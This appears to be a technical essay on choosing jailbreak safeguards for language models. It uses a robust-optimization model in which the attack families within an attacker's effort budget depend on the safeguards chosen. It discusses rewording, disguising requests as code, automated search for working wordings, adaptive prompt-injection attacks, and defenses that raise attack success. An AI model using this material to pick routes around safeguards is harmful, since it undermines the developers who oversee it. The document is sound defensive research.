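Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, fit a simple filter to prompts whose distribution depends on the filter. Attackers see the filter and reword their prompts, and larger changes cost them more. The filter has to classify all but a small share of prompts correctly, so a rare attack can slip into that share however harmful it is. (In the formula as printed, attackers move their prompts further into the blocked region, which makes them easier to catch. The example is therefore better evidence about how repeated refitting settles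 down than about evasion.)

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could measure attackers' effort. Testers try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against hours spent. The developer adds time for account bans and compares the result with how long novices would be willing to keep going. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would have a 10% chance of causing serious harm after 30 days, and jailbreaking adds 20 days to the same requests. With safeguards, the novice would reach 10% only after 50 days, and many novices would give up before then.

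This method provides both a cost and an effort budget. But it evaluates one set of safeguards instead of choosing among several. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, so it leaves out novices who change their plans to avoid a well-guarded topic.

*Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) includes such switching, though for ordinary software. The defender proposes a combination of protections, and the attacker spends effort one unit at a time on whichever attack path is best. Each unit of effort weakens the protection further.

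### From safeguards to a set of attacks

The developer lists the available safeguards and writes $x_j = 1$ for each one it uses and 0 for the others. It then groups attacks into families. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sorted 19 attacks into five groups before testing 15 defenses, and allowed each group between 5 and 80 queries per harmful request. They then dropped one group, in which the model has to play a fixed character, because it worked less well on newer models than making the harmful request directly. In the model built here, a family should contain attacks that the safeguards affect in roughly the same way, because all attacks in a family share one cost.

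Each family $k$ does harm $h_k$ and takes an attacker $c_k(x)$ hours:

$$c_k(x) = c_k + \sum_j a_{kj} x_j.$$

Here $c_k$ is the cost without safeguards, and $a_{kj}$ is the number of hours that safeguard $j$ adds to family $k$. It is negative if the safeguard makes the attack easier. With $E$ for the effort budget, the uncertainty set and the developer's problem are

$$U(x) = \{ k : c_k(x) \le E \}, \qquad \min_{x \in X} \Big\{ r(x) + \max_{k \in U(x)} h_k \Big\}.$$

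The list should include "no attack" as a family with zero cost and zero harm, so that the set is never empty.

The term $r(x)$ measures the drawbacks of the safeguards, including refusals of harmless requests, and it can be large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested a defense called Self-Defend, in which the model examines a request before answering. It let through at most 2% of unsafe requests on five of six models, but on one of those five it also refused more than half of a set of harmless requests with sensitive wording. A developer who finds it hard to weigh harm against refusals can cap one of them instead. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) maximizes the share of harmless requests that pass, subject to a limit on the share of attacks that the filter misses.

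### Three safeguards and three families

Suppose attackers have 10 hours and can reword a request, disguise it as code, or have a program search for wordings that work. The table gives the hours each type of attack takes under each safeguard, leaving aside the price of the safeguards.

| Family | Harm | No safeguard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Disguise | 7 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
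| Automated search | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Worst harm within 10 hours | | 7 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

With no safeguard, the worst attack within reach is disguise, with a harm of 7. Safeguard A trains the model on reworded requests, which adds 8 hours to the time rewording takes. The worst-case harm stays at 7, because the attacker can still use disguise. Safeguard B decodes disguised text before checking it, which adds 3 hours to the time disguise takes. This puts disguise out of reach and leaves rewording as the worst attack, with a harm of 6.

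Safeguard C also adds 3 hours to disguise. But it responds so quickly that a search program can identify sooner which wordings get through, and this shortens automated search by 3 hours. Automated search now fits into 10 hours and does 9 units of harm, so the developer would be better off with no safeguard than with C.

A fixed list can hide this. Suppose the developer lists only the families seen so far, rewording and disguise, because no attacker has had the 12 hours that automated search requires. If the developer counts disguise as blocked under C, the worst harm on the list is 6, and C looks as good as B. A fixed list of all three families at full harm avoids that mistake, but the worst harm is then 9 under every option, so the list gives the developer no reason to prefer any of them.

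Testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. A fixed list of these attacks succeeded in 3 of 61 cases. An attacker that could adapt to the defense and try up to 200 times per case succeeded in 32.

The developer can also combine safeguards. With both A and B, rewording takes 12 hours and disguise takes 11, so the attacker can't finish any listed attack in 10 hours and the worst harm is 0. Tested alone, A looks worthless and B lowers the worst harm by only one point, because each blocks only one of these two attacks. Every combination that includes C has a worst harm of 9.

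Adding up the hours assumes that safeguards do not overlap, but real safeguards do. Luo and Han found that two input filters reduced attack success by 54% and 80% when used alone. If the filters worked independently, using both would leave about 9% of the original attack success, but about 13% remained. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks. The formula for total hours therefore needs a correction term for each pair of safeguards that do similar work.

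To give the problem to a solver, the modeler can write $z_k = 1$ if the attacker uses family $k$. The obvious effort limit, $\sum_k c_k(x) z_k \le E$, does not fit the general linear form from earlier, because the decision changes the coefficients of the unknowns. As long as an attacker uses only one family, a separate limit for each family does the same job:

$$M z_k \le M + E - c_k(x), \qquad \sum_k z_k \le 1, \qquad z_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

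The constant $M$ must be at least the largest amount by which any cost can exceed the budget. Here $M$ is 4, because B and C together raise the time disguise takes to 14 hours. Under B alone, the limit for disguise becomes $4z \le 3$, which rules out disguise because $z$ must be 0 or 1. As with other all-or-nothing attacks, dualization could overstate the harm.

### How the answer depends on the budget

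With a budget of 12 hours, every option has a worst-case harm of 9, and the moving set is no more informative than the fixed list of all three families. Smaller changes in the budget also change the ranking.

| Budget in hours | No safeguard | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to just below 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 to just below 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 to just below 11 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 11 to just below 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
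| 12 or more | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Safeguard A is the only one that helps against an attacker with 6 hours, though it does nothing against an attacker with 10. B is the single best choice only when the attacker has between 9 and 11 hours, so anyone who recommends B needs evidence that the attackers who matter have about that much time.

The sharp cutoff is itself a problem because a figure of 12 hours is probably an average, and some attackers will succeed sooner. If discoveries come at a steady rate, someone with 10 hours has a 57% chance of finding an attack that takes 12 hours on average, yet the uncertainty set excludes that attack. The last column below instead multiplies each family's harm by its chance of success within 10 hours and gives the highest result.

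| Safeguards | Worst harm with a cutoff | Worst expected harm at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5.5 |
| A | 7 | 5.1 |
| B | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | 9 | 6.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 5.1 |

Now A does better than B, and adding B to A brings no further gain, whereas before it removed all harm. C is the worst option in both columns, so the case against it is the most secure result in the example.

A cautious developer could keep the cutoff and replace the average time an attack takes with the time in which even a lucky attacker would probably fail. But at a steady rate of discovery, an attack that takes 12 hours on average has a 5% chance of succeeding within 37 minutes. Using that figure would put all three families in the set under every safeguard. The cutoff fits better when the work is predictable, as when an attacker has to adapt a known method to a new filter.

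### What speaks for the middle path

Unlike a fixed list, a moving set can represent attackers who switch when one route closes and safeguards that open another route. Side effects like C's are plausible. Zhang and colleagues measured how often six models accepted unsafe requests with and without eleven defenses. In 22 of the 65 combinations of model and defense they tested, the defended model accepted more unsafe requests than the undefended one. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but some are not. A safety instruction called PriorityGoal cut the acceptance rate from 18% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model but raised it from 7.5% to 26% on a Llama model. A developer therefore has to estimate the entries $a_{kj}$ separately for each model.

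Defenses can also weaken a model against risks they do not target. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, examined 32 models with defenses against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks. Of 166 comparisons, 77% showed a statistically significant effect on some other risk, usually for the worse. They point out that an attacker could respond by switching from requesting harmful instructions to trying to extract private data. Stronger attacks revealed side effects that simple direct questions sometimes missed. The tests used to estimate $a_{kj}$ therefore need strong attacks from every family, including families the safeguard does not target.

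Another advantage is that the developer does not need a full account of what attackers want. The model requires only the harm and cost of each family and then assumes the worst choice, which errs on the side of caution. (A developer who knows more about their aims could use a near-optimal response set to narrow the range.)

The problem is also small, since fifteen safeguards, as many as Luo and Han tested, give 32,768 combinations, and a computer can check each one against a short list of families almost instantly. The problem becomes harder if an attacker can use several families within one budget. With 12 hours and no safeguards, for example, rewording and disguise together would do 13 units of harm, more than automated search. This harder version is close to the interdiction problems with up to 100 items, most of which Lefebvre and colleagues could solve within two hours. But their fastest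 method assumes that safeguards only remove options, so it would not cover C.

### Attacks that are not on the list

The strongest objection is that $U(x)$ contains only families somebody has thought of. Even a careful list can have a systematic gap. Luo and Han chose attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may miss attacks designed to beat a particular defense, which are the ones an adaptive opponent would look for.

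The fixed outer set described earlier is a partial answer. It tests whether a complete failure of the safeguards would be tolerable. It has to stay separate from $U(x)$, because if the developer added an "unknown attack" with a harm of 9 to the list, every option would again score 9.

Clymer and colleagues run a test of this kind. They simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all safeguards, after which novices already working on an attack begin to make faster progress. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer who can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. But one month would be far too slow if attackers could do great harm within a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases open. A developer can therefore use the outer set to show that a release would be too dangerous, but not to make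 the release safe.

The developer can also watch for unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal activity on recent attack prompts with its activity under each known attack method. The detector raises an alarm only when none of the known methods explains the recent prompts. A version that looks at a short window of prompts detected 46% of new methods, and one that uses the whole history detected 65%. When added to existing filters, the two versions sent a further 7 to 10 percentage points of otherwise successful jailbreaks to stricter review. An alarm is a useful signal to update the list, but many new methods would still go unnoticed. After an attacker changes methods, the short-window version also needs 12 new prompts before the old ones stop affecting its decision, and the attacker may need only one successful prompt.

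Some training may protect against families that are not on the list. *CHASE* (2026) trained a model against an attacker that invented its own prompts, and the model's resistance carried over to other kinds of attack. The trained model also refused some harmless requests involving fiction or role-play, which are common settings for jailbreaks. The developer would have to count those refusals in $r(x)$.

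### Costs that fall over time

Attackers share what they find. Suppose one attacker spends 12 hours on a working automated search and publishes it, so everyone else needs only one hour. The worst harm under B then rises from 6 to 9 for an attacker with 10 hours. The developer should therefore predict which attacks will be discovered from the budget of the most persistent person willing to share, not that of a typical attacker. There are also markets for jailbreaks, and the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price drops to what a novice might pay.

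Better AI tools have a similar effect. A tool that cuts the time every attack takes by a fifth is equivalent to raising the attacker's budget from 10 hours to 12.5. With that budget, the worst harm is 9 under A, B, C, or even A and B combined.

Planning for a range of added times, as described earlier, helps with ordinary measurement error. In the example, B is useful only if it adds more than 2 hours to the time disguise takes. If the tests are consistent with an increase of 1 to 4 hours, disguise may take only 9 hours and stay in the set, so B is no better than no safeguard.

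Ranges do not solve the problem of publication. To allow for it, the developer would have to let the time needed for every family fall to a few minutes. Every family would then be in the set whatever the safeguards, so the set would be fixed again. The assumed form of the dependence may also be wrong. Alhanouti and colleagues, whose set of gaming costs depends on a college's admission rule, warn that real costs may not change in the simple ways such a model can handle.

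The remaining response is to measure the costs repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers keep looking for jailbreaks after release, including on the internet and black markets. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) likewise treats attacks as changing over time, and supplements its filter with a monitor that searches for successful jailbreaks.

Measuring takes a lot of work because every combination of safeguards is a different system. With 15 safeguards, testing the undefended system, each safeguard alone and each pair already takes 121 rounds, or 121,000 hours of expert work at 1,000 hours per round. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, reduce the work by comparing a system's behavior with that of systems already tested. Across 82 models and 100 configurations of a single model, the method identified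 the susceptible ones fairly accurately with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation. It could help a developer decide which configurations to test fully, but it estimates susceptibility to known attacks, not how many hours a new attack would take.

Repeated updates may also fail to converge. Zhu and Han prove that their cycle of collecting prompts and refitting the filter converges if any change in the filter produces a smaller change in the next one. In the earlier example, where the filter's best strictness $x$ equals the volume of attacks, the updates converged when the volume was $1 - 0.8x$. If attackers react more strongly and the volume is $1 - 1.2x$, though never below zero, the updates get larger until the developer alternates between the strictest filter and no filter. Smaller adjustments would help in this example, but they would also slow the response to new attacks.

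### Attackers who differ

The model assumes a single attacker budget, but a public language model faces many kinds of attackers. Suppose 80% of them have 6 hours and 20% have 10. The average worst harm is then 6.2 with no safeguard, 1.4 with A, 6 with B and 6.6 with C. A has by far the lowest average, although it doesn't reduce the worst harm from attackers with 10 hours.

The developer can give each group $g$ its own uncertainty set and weight the groups by their shares $p_g$:

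$$\min_{x \in X} \Big\{ r(x) + \sum_g p_g \max_{k \in U_g(x)} h_k \Big\}.$$

The shares could come from estimates like those Clymer and colleagues use for how long novices will persist, though they describe their own model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The rarest attackers are the hardest to estimate and may have the largest budgets. If one successful attack would be a disaster, the developer should plan for the largest plausible budget instead of an average, even if this makes several safeguards look equally good.

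Differences in attackers' aims matter less for the guarantee but can distort the choice of safeguard. An attacker who needs what automated search provides gains nothing from switching to rewording. If the model assumes such an attacker will switch, it may overstate the harm that remains after a safeguard blocks automated search, and the developer may reject a good safeguard.

### Safeguards that are themselves large models

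The calculation is small only because it treats each safeguard as already built. Many safeguards are themselves language models. Most of the filters that Luo and Han tested have 7 to 20 billion parameters, and their most secure combination has 43 billion in total. Exact methods cannot choose values for that many parameters, let alone for the weights of the model that the filters protect.

Training has to rely instead on approximate methods, such as the one in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024), which are not guaranteed to find the worst case. A developer could use such methods to produce several candidate safeguards, measure how each changes the effort an attack requires, and then use the moving set to choose among them. None of the replies to the other objections extends the use of the moving set to training itself.

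### Choosing a fixed set, a moving set or a full game

A fixed set suits a developer who needs protection against a broad range of conditions that the safeguards do not influence. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes AI safety this way, with a designer who chooses a policy and an adversary who picks the worst shift within a set of plausible changes to the expected data.

A full game becomes worthwhile when attackers choose their next step based on what just happened. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who can switch to another path after failing at one security control, and a defender who has to balance delaying attackers against inconveniencing legitimate users. The paper warns that assuming attackers follow a simple rule can lead to large losses for the defender. Han and Zhu had to settle for a local approximation of their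 game because the possible prompts in a conversation, unlike attack paths through a network, do not form a known structure.

If a single unlisted attack could cause unacceptable harm before the developer can react, no result from the three models is enough to justify a release. Otherwise, the following checklist can guide the choice.

| What to check | Fixed set | Moving set | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
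| Effect of safeguards on attackers' effort | Negligible, or nobody has measured it | Tests give a range for every family, including side effects | Changes from one move to the next |
| Knowledge of attackers' aims | None required | Harm of each family | Gains and losses from each move |
| Knowledge of attackers' budgets | None required | A range within which the ranking of safeguards stays the same | Cost of each further attempt |
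| Size of the developer's decision | Up to full model weights, with approximate training | A short list of finished safeguards | Few options per move, or a known structure such as a network |
| Speed of change | Attacks stay within the set | Slower than the developer can retest | Slower than the developer can re-estimate the payoffs |
| Most suitable use | Testing whether a total failure of safeguards would be tolerable | Comparing safeguards and rejecting those with bad side effects | Planning responses during an attack |
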